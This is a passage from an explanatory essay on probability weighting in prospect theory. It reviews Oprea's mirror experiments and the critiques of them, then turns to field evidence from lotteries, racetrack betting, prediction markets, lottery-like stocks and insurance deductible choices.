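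Researchers could also test whether noise is the main cause of the curve by asking people the same questions many times. If it is, people whose answers vary more should have flatter curves, and people whose answers hardly vary should come close to using the true probabilities.

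## Are these choices preferences or mistakes?

Someone who values a 5% chance of $100 at $14 may like long shots, or may have misjudged what the gamble is worth. The weighting curve looks the same in both cases. The economist Ryan Oprea tried to distinguish the two explanations by removing the risk from gambles and checking whether the usual pattern disappeared.

### The same boxes with and without risk

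Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to value sets of 100 boxes containing money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 held nothing. Participants valued each set under two payment rules:

- Under the lottery rule, they received the contents of one box opened at random, which gave them a 90% chance of $25.
- Under the "deterministic mirror" rule, they received the average of all 100 boxes, which was $22.50 for sure.

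A person's attitude to risk can make the lottery worth more or less than $22.50 to them, but the mirror is worth exactly $22.50 to anyone who prefers more money to less, so any other valuation of it is an error. Each participant valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, mostly by choosing between the boxes and a list of sure amounts that rose in $1 steps. Some people valued the lotteries first, and others valued the mirrors first.

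In all, 673 people took part. The main version had 184 online participants, and an earlier run with a typo in the instructions had 186. Another 100 people used a different valuation method, 90 had easier arithmetic, and 113 were students who had more training and payments five times as large.

The fourfold pattern also appeared in the mirrors. People overvalued the riskless version of a 10% chance of $25 and undervalued the riskless version of a 90% chance, and the reverse held for losses. In the main version, the fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

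Loss aversion also appeared with mirrors, at about 80% of its strength in the lotteries. In one task, half the boxes held a loss of $10 and the other half held a gain that varied from row to row. The mirror pays the average of all the boxes, so people should accept it whenever the gain is above $10. Someone who refuses it when the gain is $16 is turning down a sure $3.

The same people tended to show the pattern in both formats. The correlation between a person's average deviation in mirrors and in lotteries was .62. Oprea classified 59% of participants as showing the pattern at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries. Only 14% showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors, which is what we would expect of everyone who showed the pattern if it came purely from attitudes to risk.

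Difficulty with arithmetic does not seem to have caused the pattern, because using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of thinking the problem through and settle for a rough guess. Participants who answered quickly, contradicted themselves on repeated questions or did badly on a short reasoning test showed a stronger pattern in both formats. The students showed a weaker pattern in both, and their mirror pattern was 82% as strong as their lottery pattern.

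Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from complexity, meaning the effort or difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth. On this view, overweighting a small chance is mostly a mistake.

### Did people understand the boxes?

Uri Simonsohn criticised the experiment on the research blog Data Colada, summarising a 2025 paper that he wrote with Daniel Banki, Robert Walatka and George Wu. Their main objection is that many participants did not understand the task.

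Before valuing anything, participants answered the same four questions about each format, using a set of boxes in which half held $16 and the rest held nothing. One question was about the chance that $16 would be added to their earnings, which is 50% for the lottery but 0% for the mirror, because the mirror always pays $8. Of the participants, 75% made at least one error.

About 21% of participants also gave incoherent valuations, putting a higher value on a set that was clearly worse. The rate in earlier studies was about 3%. Even among participants who had made no errors on the questions, 12.4% did this, which is higher than the overall rate in any of the earlier studies the critics examined.

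The critics found that, among the quarter of participants who made no errors, the median person valued mirrors at their expected value and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. If complexity alone caused the pattern, the people who understood the task best should have valued the two formats more similarly.

### How careless answers imitate probability weighting

Confused participants could produce the pattern in two ways. Some may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries and valued them as such. Others may have answered at random or chosen answers near the middle of the list, which looks like probability weighting even if nobody has any attitude to risk.

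Suppose the list runs from $0 to $25. Random answers average $12.50, whatever the boxes contain. A 10% chance of $25 has an expected value of $2.50, so most of the list lies above it and a random answer is usually too high. A 90% chance of $25 has an expected value of $22.50, so a random answer is usually too low.

The table shows three invented groups of 100 people. The careful people in them always state the expected value.

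| Group | Average value of a 10% chance of $25 | Average value of a 90% chance of $25 | Median value of a 10% chance | People who value the 10% chance above the 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 are careful | $2.50 | $22.50 | $2.50 | None |
| 80 are careful, 20 answer at random | $4.50 | $20.50 | $2.50 | About 10 |
| All 100 move a fifth of the way from the expected value to the middle of the list | $4.50 | $20.50 | $4.50 | None |

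An experimenter would infer the decision weights by dividing the average values by $25. In the second and third groups, the weights are .18 for a 10% chance and .82 for a 90% chance. The average curve in Imai and colleagues' meta-analysis has almost the same weights, .18 and .81. With losses, the same careless answers make people look cautious about unlikely losses and willing to gamble on likely ones, which completes the fourfold pattern.

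The share of people who value the 10% chance above the 90% chance gives a rough idea of how many answered at random, since someone answering at random will make this error almost half the time. *The emerging debate on Oprea's paper on complexity and Prospect Theory* (2025), a post on an economics blog, quotes the critics' figures, in which 14.8% of participants made the error with mirrors and 13.9% with lotteries. If careful people never make it, about 30% of participants answered at random.

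A 3% error rate, like the one in earlier studies, would imply that about 6% of participants answered at random. That would raise the average value of the 10% chance only from $2.50 to $3.10, so random answers probably explain little of the weighting curve in those studies. Random answers also cannot explain why the median student in 1992 valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, because a few careless people would not move the median that far.

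But the third group in the table gives perfectly coherent answers and still has a distorted curve, and its median also moves. A low rate of incoherent answers therefore does not rule out a general drift towards the middle of the list.

### Means, medians and training

In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) disputed the critics' use of medians. On average, error-free participants still showed the fourfold pattern and loss aversion in mirrors, and the departures from expected value were highly significant in every task. About 75% of the deviations went in the direction that prospect theory predicts, in mirrors as well as lotteries. Oprea called the median a "knife's edge" statistic, because a small change in the answers would have moved it away from expected value. Among people who made just one or two errors on the questions, the median also showed the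 pattern in both formats.

The median shows that the typical error-free participant could value a mirror correctly, and the average shows that the other participants' errors leaned in one direction. In the second group in the table, the average is distorted even though 80 of the 100 people make no mistakes, so a biased average is weak evidence about how most people value gambles.

The two sides also disagree about what the errors on the questions mean. Oprea designed the questions to teach people the payment rules. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and had no incentive to answer correctly the first time. The error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first question to the last. Only 10% of participants consistently answered the mirror questions as though they were about lotteries.

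Oprea therefore thinks the errors mostly measure low effort. As evidence, he points out that people who made more errors showed a stronger pattern in lotteries as well as in mirrors. If the errors came from mistaking mirrors for lotteries, people who made more of them should have shown a stronger pattern only in mirrors.

That is a good argument against one kind of confusion, but the valuations of people who made little effort may still not show how attentive people value gambles. The economics blog post also argues that if the training had worked, people who made errors during it should have ended up behaving like those who made none, and they did not. The post suggests testing understanding again at the end of the experiment. In his initial reply, Oprea put off discussing the high rate of incoherent answers, but noted that a similar study by Ferdinand Vieider had found few of them and reached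 much the same conclusions.

Oprea says that the argument has always depended on the correlation between errors in lotteries and errors in mirrors, not on the errors being equally large. That correlation was above .5 in every version and about as strong among error-free participants. If the people who make these errors in mirrors also show the pattern in lotteries, they are probably using the same mental shortcuts in both.

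Simonsohn thinks careless answers could produce the correlation. In the second group in the table, the 20 random answerers would have large errors in both formats and the other 80 would have none, which alone would create a strong correlation. In the *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea answers that the mirrors were meant to detect this kind of careless response. He describes what the critics call measurement error as a shortcut for coping with a difficult task.

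The two sides now largely agree that careless answers can mimic prospect theory. They disagree about whether people were as careless in earlier experiments, and the difference in incoherent answers suggests they were not.

The critics tried to isolate people's real attitudes to risk by subtracting each person's mirror errors from their lottery deviations, and Oprea notes that little of the pattern remained. But if some participants took the mirrors for lotteries, the subtraction also removes real attitudes to risk. And if risk makes a problem harder to think about, some of what remains may still be error. The remainder could therefore understate or overstate people's real attitudes.

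### Choices without a list

A direct choice between two options avoids the problem with the list. Suppose people choose between $2.50 for sure and a 10% chance of $25. Random answers push the result towards an even split, so they can weaken a majority preference but cannot create or reverse one.

George Wu, one of the critics, ran an experiment of this kind with both lotteries and mirrors. According to Data Colada, people who faced lotteries took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones. There was no such difference with mirrors. The difference with lotteries is evidence that people like long shots, because random answers would not create it. The share who took the 10% lottery is not evidence on its own, because it was about half, which random answers would also produce.

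Vieider's results suggest the opposite. According to Oprea, Vieider found that people made nearly identical direct choices with mirrors and with lotteries. The two experiments used different instructions and different choices, so a single study that varied both would help explain the disagreement.

### Two meanings of "preference"

Peter Wakker (2025) objects to Oprea's reasoning, even if the data are right. In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, he accepts that people can make the same errors with riskless sums and expects better experiments to confirm it. But he argues that a pattern in risky choices does not stop being a risk preference because it also occurs elsewhere, just as we still call people human even if they share 97% of their genes with other apes.

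Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "preference". Economists usually mean whatever a person's choices reveal, sensible or not. Oprea defines it in a footnote as the ranking of options that should count when judging a person's welfare. Someone who keeps paying $14 for a 5% chance of $100 has a preference for doing so in the usual sense, which the experiment does not refute, but may have no such preference in Oprea's sense.

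Wakker also argues that Kahneman and Tversky never claimed the pattern was rational or limited to risk. They called its consequences "normatively unacceptable" and based the value function partly on how the senses work. Finding the same distortions in riskless valuations would therefore support their account.

Oprea agrees that prospect theory is descriptive and that its patterns are real. He says it has long been interpreted in two ways, as a description of people's tastes for risk or of the shortcuts they use because valuing gambles is hard. His experiment is meant to support the second interpretation, so Wakker's objection does not count against that conclusion, but it does count against anyone who cites the experiment as a refutation of prospect theory. Wakker checked all 35 works that had cited the experiment by April 2025 and found that none had noticed the problem.

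### When people know there is no risk

The largest test so far, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026), compared risky choices with riskless tasks designed to resemble them, using over 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. It covered small-stakes risk aversion, such as refusing an even chance to win $11 or lose $10, and the common-ratio effect, in which people switch to the riskier option when both chances shrink. It did not cover the fourfold pattern.

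Suppose that 80 of Oprea's 100 boxes hold 4,000 and the rest are empty, so the mirror pays 3,200. Someone who takes a sure 3,000 instead loses 200 for no reason. If one mirror has 20 boxes holding 4,000 and another has 25 holding 3,000, they pay 800 and 750, and the person should again choose the one with the larger prize. Choosing the 3,000 in the first case and the 800 in the second would reproduce the common-ratio effect, but the pattern would be a mistake, because neither choice involves risk.

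Some people wrongly thought that a riskless task involved risk, and the experimenters dealt with this in two ways. In some versions, they highlighted that there was no risk. In the main experiment, they also checked how each person understood each task, so they could look separately at the tasks that people had understood. With both methods, small-stakes risk aversion and the common-ratio effect remained strong in the risky choices but became much weaker in the riskless ones.

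Bernheim and colleagues also considered six possible reasons for a pattern to appear in both kinds of task, three of which would imply that people could improve their risky choices. After removing the confused answers, they attributed the little that remained of the pattern to reasons that do not imply room for improvement.

This is strong evidence against inferring that risky choices are mistakes just because similar riskless choices are mistakes. It is only indirect evidence about small chances, since neither of the two effects requires people to overweight small chances. It also does not prove that the risky choices reflect real preferences. People could recognize that a task has no risk and solve it correctly, but still use a poor shortcut when a task involves risk.

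Oprea raises the possibility that risk itself is confusing, citing an experiment by Alejandro Martínez-Marquina, Muriel Niederle and Emanuel Vespa. People in the experiment bid too much for an object of uncertain value 20 percentage points less often when they received its average value for sure.

Enke and Graeber (2026), in *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, provide more evidence for it. They reanalysed data in which people made the same choice between a gamble and a sure amount five times. Across 948 such choices, people chose inconsistently more often when the gamble's outcomes varied more, with a correlation of .53.

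Their note responds to another part of Bernheim and colleagues' study, which asked whether low confidence is a sign of a poor choice. Participants who were unsure about their decision showed less small-stakes risk aversion and a weaker common-ratio effect. If low confidence did indicate a poor choice, this would mean that people who do not show these effects are the ones making mistakes. But the most common reason participants gave for their uncertainty was that they could not know what they would receive. Bernheim and colleagues concluded that low confidence often has nothing to do with whether people think they could have chosen better.

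Enke and Graeber repeated that part of the study with 206 people and added a question. When people's main reason for being unsure was not knowing what they would receive, 74% of answers said that the risk made it hard to tell which option was best for them. So most people had understood the question about confidence. Enke and Graeber agree that low confidence does not by itself prove a mistake, and that economists have not agreed on whether small-stakes risk aversion or the common-ratio effect is a mistake. They suggest that some choices reflect imperfect information about which option a person would prefer, rather than an error or an unusual taste.

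### Should an analyst respect the weights or correct them?

Whether these choices are preferences or mistakes affects how economists judge whether a purchase or a policy makes someone better off. Suppose Helen faces a 5% chance of losing $1,000. The average loss is $50, but the 1992 curve for losses gives a 5% chance a weight of .11. With a straight value function, she would pay up to about $110 to remove the risk, so she would accept a company's offer to remove it for $80.

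- If the weight expresses what Helen wants, she pays $80 for something worth $110 to her and is $30 better off.
- If the weight is a mistake, and she would value the risk at $50 on reflection, she is $30 worse off.

An analyst who treats Helen's probability weighting as a preference would welcome the sale, while one who treats it as a mistake might want to discourage the sale. Her choice is consistent with both views, so it cannot show which is right.

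If the weight comes from an experiment with a price list, Helen may instead have stated $110 only because her answer drifted about an eighth of the way towards the middle of a list that ran from $0 to $1,000. When a company quotes her a single price, she might refuse to pay more than $50. An analyst who corrected her purchases would then be fixing an error that she makes only in the laboratory.

Oprea argues that analysts should not use these weights to measure welfare or design policy. He adds that a mistake in his sense can still be sensible, because the effort saved by a rough guess may outweigh the loss of accuracy. He also cites two studies in which people endorsed the axioms of expected utility theory but violated them in their choices, which suggests that at least some people would want to correct their own decisions.

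Wakker also favours correcting the weights, but thinks prospect theory is useful for this. In a 2001 paper, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Wakker proposed measuring the distortions in people's choices and then removing them to find the underlying tastes. In Helen's case, the analyst would measure her weight of .11, replace it with .05, and keep her value function as the measure of how much she minds losing $1,000. This works only if the weight is an error and the shape of the value function is not. If that shape also came from a shortcut, the analyst would need to correct it too.

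Bernheim and colleagues argue that analysts should treat a person's choice as a guide to their welfare unless there is evidence that the choice is improvable. A choice is improvable if someone with the same information and full knowledge of the person's goals, but perfect ability to pursue them, would choose differently. They consider it worse to discard a good choice than to keep a bad one, partly because the evidence may be used to overrule people's decisions.

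The usual way to find such evidence is to check whether people understood the facts. If Helen thinks the chance of loss is 20% when it is really 5%, her willingness to pay $110 does not show what she would want if she knew the real odds. If she knows the chance is 5% and understands the company's offer, the test gives no reason to disregard her choice.

That does not show that her choice is good. In the riskless tasks, where the experimenters knew the right answer, checking people's understanding missed a substantial share of the choices they could have improved. The same test gave no reason to attribute small-stakes risk aversion or the common-ratio effect to misunderstanding, but it may have missed errors there too. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that economists need better ways to detect choices that people could improve.

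## Do people overpay for small chances in lotteries, betting and insurance?

A lottery ticket offers a small chance of a large gain, and an insurance policy removes a small chance of a large loss. Kahneman and Tversky reduced these purchases to two questions, each put to 72 people:

- Problem 14 offered a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 or a sure 5. The chance attracted 72%.
- Problem 14' offered a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing 5,000 or a sure loss of 5. The sure loss attracted 83%.

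Choosing the gamble in Problem 14 is like buying a lottery ticket for 5, and choosing the sure loss in Problem 14' is like paying an insurance premium of 5. Both prices equal the average payout, whereas real tickets and policies usually cost more. Under Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas, the typical person would pay about 40 for the ticket and about 22 for the insurance, but the formulas are unreliable for chances this small.

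### Insurance that works half the time

People value some kinds of protection against small risks more than others. In Problem 9, Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine an insurance policy that was only just worth its premium. The company then offered an alternative, called probabilistic insurance, for half the premium. If damage happened on an odd day of the month, the customer would pay the other half and the company would cover the loss. If it happened on an even day, the company would refund the payment and the customer would bear the loss. Eighty percent of the students rejected this policy.

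Under expected utility theory, anyone with a concave utility curve should accept it. Suppose a person with wealth W faces a chance p of losing x and will pay a premium of at most y for full cover. Set u(W − x) = 0 and u(W) = 1.

1. Being just willing to pay y means that u(W − y) = 1 − p.
2. Under probabilistic insurance, the person suffers the loss with chance p/2, ends with W − y with chance p/2, and otherwise ends with W − y/2. The expected utility is (p/2)(1 − p) + (1 − p)u(W − y/2).
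3. This is greater than 1 − p whenever u(W − y/2) > 1 − p/2.
4. The number 1 − p/2 is halfway between u(W) and u(W − y). A concave curve is higher than that at W − y/2, so the condition holds.

Money matters more as a person gets poorer, so paying the first half of the premium reduces the customer's utility less than paying the second half. The customer therefore gets half the protection for less than half the utility loss of paying the full premium.

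The advantage is small, however. Suppose Ian has $100,000, logarithmic utility and a 1% risk of losing $50,000. He would pay up to $691 for full cover, and he should prefer probabilistic insurance by an amount worth about 60 cents. A difference this small could lead people who choose carelessly to split evenly, but it would not easily explain why 80% refuse.

Prospect theory explains the refusals because halving a small chance reduces its decision weight by less than half. On the 1992 curve for losses, cutting a risk from 5% to 2.5% lowers its weight by .039, from .111 to .072, while removing the remaining 2.5% lowers it by .072. Some students may also have distrusted such a strange contract.

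In *Probabilistic Insurance* (1997), Peter Wakker, Richard Thaler and Amos Tversky asked people about a policy with a 1% chance of not paying a valid claim. People wanted the premium cut by more than 20% to accept that risk, whereas expected utility theory implies a cut of little more than 1%.

Kahneman and Tversky point out that many precautions, such as fitting a burglar alarm, replacing old tyres and giving up smoking, work like probabilistic insurance because they reduce a risk without removing it. Even people who buy a lot of insurance face risks that their policies do not cover. A policy's appeal may therefore depend on how the company divides up the risks, since the company can promise to cover the full cost of a fire in a policy that covers no other danger.

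### State lotteries

American states sold nearly $105 billion of lottery tickets in 2024 and paid out about $70 billion in prizes, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Why Do States Continue to Run Lotteries?* The two big multi-state games, Mega Millions and Powerball, return much less. Under their early 2020 formats, the average payout was about 30 cents before tax for each dollar spent.

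Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, used sales of these two games in 2,035 draws from 2010 to 2020 to estimate how much weight buyers give to each prize. Because higher sales themselves raise the jackpot, the researchers relied on the random variation created by rollovers. If nobody wins the jackpot, the money rolls over to the next draw, and whether somebody wins is random after accounting for the number of tickets sold. In California, an unclaimed second prize also rolls over. To measure the effect of price, they studied the two occasions when a game raised its ticket price from $1 to $2.

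Their estimates imply roughly the following:

- Adding 10 cents to the expected value of the jackpot raises sales by about 17%.
- Cutting the ticket price by 10 cents raises sales by about 5%.
- Adding 10 cents to the expected value of the second prize has no detectable effect.

A risk-averse buyer who used the true probabilities would instead prefer the price cut to the larger jackpot. The price cut saves 10 cents for sure, while the larger jackpot adds 10 cents on average, all of it to someone about to become very rich.

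Lockwood and colleagues convert these responses into a decision weight with a simple relationship:

response to jackpot ÷ response to price = (decision weight ÷ probability) × (value of an extra dollar to a winner ÷ its value now)

The left side is 1.7 ÷ 0.5, or 3.4. If a dollar mattered as much to a jackpot winner as to anyone else, the weight would be 3.4 times the probability. A dollar matters much less to a winner, so the weight must be larger. Using a utility curve much like Bernoulli's, Lockwood and colleagues estimate that buyers give the jackpot a weight 221 times its true probability. By that estimate, buyers treat a chance of 1 in 300 million as though it were about 1 in 1.4 million.

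Only the factor of 3.4 comes from the sales data. The other factor, about 65, comes from the assumed utility curve, and a more sharply bent curve would make the weight larger. The figure of 221 is therefore much less certain than the finding that buyers care more about jackpots than about prices.

The usual weighting curves are hard to reconcile with how little lottery sales respond to the second prize. The 1992 curve for gains gives the jackpot a weight about 2,000 times its probability, and the second prize, which has odds of 1 in 12 million, a weight about 580 times its probability. An extra dollar is also worth far more to someone who wins one million than to someone who wins a hundred million, so sales should respond strongly to the second prize. Yet in 2014 the second prize in California varied between $183,000 and $7.7 million, which moved its expected value from about 3 cents to $1,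 and sales hardly changed.

Lockwood and colleagues found that none of three standard formulas could fit both responses, so they used a rule that adds a fixed extra weight to the best outcome and otherwise weights outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Under that rule, a very small chance gets extra weight only if it is a chance of the top prize, as in the rank-dependent version of prospect theory. A simpler possibility is that buyers do not notice the second prize, since the games advertise the jackpot.

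People who enjoy imagining a win get pleasure from a lottery ticket as long as the chance of winning is not zero. That pleasure can make them behave as though small chances were larger than they are, even when they judge the odds correctly.

Lockwood and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative panel to estimate how much of the demand for lotteries came from mistakes. People spent more on them if they had weaker financial knowledge, made more statistical errors or reported problems with self-control. The researchers predict from the survey that Americans would spend 43% less if they had none of these problems and knew the true average return. In their model based on these results, about 30% of the gap between decision weight and probability comes from bias, and the rest from motives such as anticipation. These percentages assume that the measured weaknesses cause the spending, which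 a survey cannot prove.

The survey also contradicts the idea that lottery buyers are simply too optimistic. Respondents thought on average that lotteries return 29% of their revenue to players, when the true figure is 60%. That mistake should reduce sales. But people who underestimate the average return may still overestimate their chance of winning the jackpot.

### Long shots at the racetrack

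People who bet on horses lose a larger share of their stakes on outsiders than on favourites, which economists call the favourite-longshot bias. Researchers have found it at racetracks around the world, with few exceptions, including some studies of Hong Kong and Japan. Snowberg and Wolfers measured it in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (2010), using all 6.4 million horse starts in the United States from 1992 to 2001. Bettors lost about 61% of their stakes on horses with odds of 100 to 1 or longer and 5.5% on favourites. Betting at random would have lost 23%.

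A 100-to-1 horse on which bettors lose 61% on average wins about once in 260 races, a chance of 0.39%. After allowing for the 23% loss on a random bet, its odds correspond to a chance of about 0.76%, about twice the actual chance. Prelec's weighting formula fits the racetrack data well with α = .93, which gives a curve much closer to a straight line than laboratory estimates do. With α = .65, the formula would give the same 0.39% chance a weight of about 4.8%.

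Two theories explain these odds equally well. In one, bettors know the true chances but love risk, so they accept a worse average return for a chance at a bigger payout. In the other, bettors care only about the average payoff but give small chances too much weight. Economists can fit any set of odds on winning with either a utility curve, as in the first theory, or a weighting curve, as in the second.

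Snowberg and Wolfers separated the theories with bets on combinations of horses. An exacta is a bet on which horses will come first and second, in that order. Take horse A at 4 to 1 and horse B at 9 to 1. If bettors weight each stage of the bet separately, the weighting theory implies these odds:

1. The odds on A reflect a weighted chance of 1/5, and the odds on B reflect one of 1/10.
2. If A wins, B is competing for second place without A. Its weighted chance is then (1/10) ÷ (4/5) = 1/8.
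3. The weighted chance of A first and B second is 1/5 × 1/8 = 1/40, which means odds of 39 to 1.
4. The reverse order has a weighted chance of 1/10 × (1/5 ÷ 9/10) = 1/45, which means odds of 44 to 1.

The average odds for such pairs were 39 to 1 and 44 to 1. The risk-love theory implies that bettors should accept a noticeably worse return on these combinations, because they are riskier than bets on either horse to win.

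Snowberg and Wolfers compared the two theories on three kinds of combination bet. Each error percentage is the average gap between a theory's implied price and the actual price.

| Bet | Number of bets | Error if bettors love risk | Error if bettors weight chances | Share of bets where weighting was closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two horses, in order | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| First two horses, in either order | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
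| First three horses, in order | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

The weighting theory did better in every case, though neither theory predicted prices well for the longest-odds combinations. The conclusion depends on bettors weighting the chance of each stage separately. If they instead weighted the overall chance of the combination, the two theories would imply the same odds, and the test would not distinguish them.

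Snowberg and Wolfers call the winning theory "misperceptions", but they acknowledge that the same weights could express a preference for particular gambles. The test shows that bettors distort probabilities, but not whether they believe the distorted numbers.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studies Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States, using about 314,000 prices for contracts on 12,403 events, from the market's opening in 2021 to April 2025.

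Prices were generally good forecasts and became more accurate as a market approached its close. But buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while contracts costing more than 50 cents earned a small profit. When a low price is even slightly too high, buyers lose a large share of their money. A 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40% on average, whereas a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time gains only about 3%.

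Every trade on Kalshi has a "maker", who offers a price, and a "taker", who accepts it. Makers lost 9.6% per contract on average and takers 31.5%. In Bürgi and colleagues' model, traders disagree about how likely events are, and those with the most extreme views become takers because they would rather pay a higher price than risk missing the trade. This disagreement can explain why takers do worse, but the model reproduces both groups' losses on cheap contracts only if traders also slightly overstate small probabilities.

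The bias was present in markets with high and low trading volumes, and in both large and small transactions. Some evidence suggests that it weakened in early 2025, when the difference in profits between cheap and expensive contracts was less than half as large as in 2024.

The bias also varies by subject. On Kalshi, it was strongest for cryptocurrencies and much weaker for politics and entertainment. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reports that other researchers found an especially large bias in weather markets on Polymarket, a rival platform. According to the same paper, combining different categories, price ranges and times to closing can hide opposite movements and change the measured bias.

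A fixed weighting curve would distort a 5% chance by the same amount whether it concerned bitcoin or an election. The differences between subjects suggest that beliefs matter too, or that the subjects attract different kinds of trader. Prediction markets are a particularly poor test of decision weights because nobody knows the true probability when they trade.

### Stocks that resemble lottery tickets

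Nicholas Barberis and Ming Huang apply the same idea to the stock market in *Stocks as Lotteries* (2008). Suppose a share has a 1% chance of being worth $100 and is otherwise worthless. Its expected value is $1, but the 1992 curve gives a 1% chance a weight of .055, so someone with a straight value function would pay $5.50 for the share.

Standard finance theory implies that investors should ignore a single share's lottery-like payoff, because it has almost no effect on a portfolio of hundreds of shares. In Barberis and Huang's model, some investors diversify less and put a large amount into the lottery-like share, because that gives their whole portfolio a small chance of a very large gain. Other investors hold none of it, and both groups are equally content with their choice. The share is overpriced and earns a poor average return.

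Brian Boyer, Todd Mitton and Keith Vorkink (2010) tested this in *Expected Idiosyncratic Skewness* by predicting which American stocks would have the most lottery-like returns. After adjusting for standard risk factors, the fifth of stocks predicted to be least lottery-like earned about 1% a month more than the fifth predicted to be most lottery-like. This fits the model, but overoptimistic investors would also bid up a share that might become the next big success.

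### Paying too much for a low deductible

Insurance buyers also choose a deductible, the part of a loss they bear themselves. Kahneman and Tversky noted that people often prefer a policy with limited cover and a low deductible to a comparable one with more cover and a higher deductible. A risk-averse person should do the opposite and insure the largest losses first.

In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (2010), the economist Justin Sydnor studied the deductibles chosen by 50,000 home insurance customers. The options were $100, $250, $500 and $1,000. A typical customer who chose $500 paid a premium of $715 a year, but would have paid $615 with a $1,000 deductible. Customers made claims at a rate of about 5% a year, so for the extra $100, the lower deductible saved them at most $25 a year on average.

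Under expected utility theory, customers who pay $100 for a 5% chance of saving $500 on their deductible must be extremely risk averse. The theory cannot explain people refusing small bets for the same reason. Probability weighting helps, but may not be enough. The saving is worth $100 only if the 5% chance has a decision weight of .20. The 1992 curve for losses gives a weight of .11, which makes the saving worth about $56. Loss aversion could make up the difference. If customers feel the deductible as a loss but think of the premium as an ordinary price, the saving counts 2.25 times as much and is worth about $125. They may also have overestimated their chance of making a claim, or taken whatever their agent suggested.

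In *The Nature of Risk Preferences* (2013), Levon Barseghyan, Francesca Molinari, Ted O'Donoghue and Joshua Teitelbaum estimated these distortions directly from the deductibles that 4,170 households chose for car collision, other car damage and home insurance. They used the insurer's records to estimate each household's chance of making a claim, then estimated the utility curve and the distortion of probability together. Differences in the prices households faced helped to separate the two.

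Households behaved as though a 2% chance of a claim were about 8%, a 5% chance about 11% and a 10% chance about 16%. The 1992 curve for losses gives these chances weights of .06, .11 and .17. The match is surprisingly close, given that the 1992 curve came from 25 students answering questions about gambles.

### Can purchases separate weights from beliefs?

A household that treats a 5% risk as though it were 11% may know the risk and overweight it, or may believe that it is 11%. It would choose the same deductible either way. Barseghyan and colleagues left both explanations open in their main study, because each coverage has only two outcomes, a claim or no claim.

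A companion paper, *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data* (2013), proposes a method for separating probability weighting from false beliefs about risk, using choices with at least three outcomes. The method works because, in cumulative prospect theory, an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the possible outcomes, whereas a false belief about an event stays the same wherever the event ranks.

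Suppose Julia faces a 5% risk of storm damage and a 5% risk of burglary, and never suffers both in the same year. A storm would cost her more than a burglary under one insurance policy, and less under another.

- If she overweights chances according to rank, the worse event has a weight of .11 and the other has a weight of .06. When she changes policy, the storm's weight falls from .11 to .06 and the burglary's rises by the same amount.
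- If she believes that storms have an 11% chance and uses that number directly, the storm counts as .11 under both policies.

An economist who observed how much Julia would pay for each policy could therefore tell overweighting from a false belief. Barseghyan and colleagues illustrated the method with simulated choices. It would fail if weights do not depend on rank, as Bernheim and Sprenger's experiments suggest, because Julia would then overweight the same event under every policy, just as she would if she held a false belief about its probability.

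Researchers could also ask people what they think the odds are. The lottery survey asked about average returns, but those answers cannot show how people see a 1-in-300-million chance. Researchers would need data on both beliefs and purchases from the same people, and even then someone might report a number they had just read but act on a different impression when buying.

### Insurance that people do not buy

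Katherine Wagner found in *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (2022) that fewer than 60% of American homeowners in high-risk flood zones bought flood insurance, although premiums were only about two thirds of the expected payouts. This suggests that people don't always overweight unlikely losses. In Problem 14', by contrast, most people paid the full average loss to remove a remote risk.

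Several things could explain the difference without changing the weighting curve. Homeowners may not know the odds, expect the government to help after a disaster, or ignore the risk of flooding if they have never experienced it. Justin Gallagher's *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014) supports the last explanation. Purchases of flood insurance rose sharply the year after a flood and then gradually returned to their earlier level, although one flood barely changes the risk of another. People may also treat a very small chance as zero, which Kahneman and Tversky allowed for. But prospect theory does not specify when people will ignore a small chance and when they will overweight it, so it can fit both eager buyers and uninsured homeowners after the fact.

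Prospect theory implies that people gamble on likely losses, so they should be least willing to insure against them. But in *Behavioral Bias and the Demand for Bicycle and Flood Insurance*, Mark Browne, Christian Knoller and Andreas Richter (2015) found that a German insurer's customers were more inclined to buy optional cover against bicycle theft, a fairly common and modest loss, than against floods.

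Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people buy more insurance against rare, large losses or likely, small ones. In the 1970s, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people in laboratory games bought more insurance against the likely, small losses, even when the average loss was the same. Susan Laury, Melayne McInnes and Todd Swarthout (2009) found the reverse in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, in which participants could lose real money. Stated odds and real stakes may encourage people to insure against rare losses in an experiment, but homeowners rarely see the odds set out so clearly.

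In *Predicting Insurance Demand from Risk Attitudes* (2022), Johannes Jaspersen, Marc Ragin and Justin Sydnor tested whether laboratory measures can forecast who buys insurance. They measured utility curvature, probability weighting, loss aversion and preference for certainty in 1,730 people, who then made 12 insurance choices with different prices and chances of loss. The researchers used 17 models, including expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory, to forecast these choices from the measurements.

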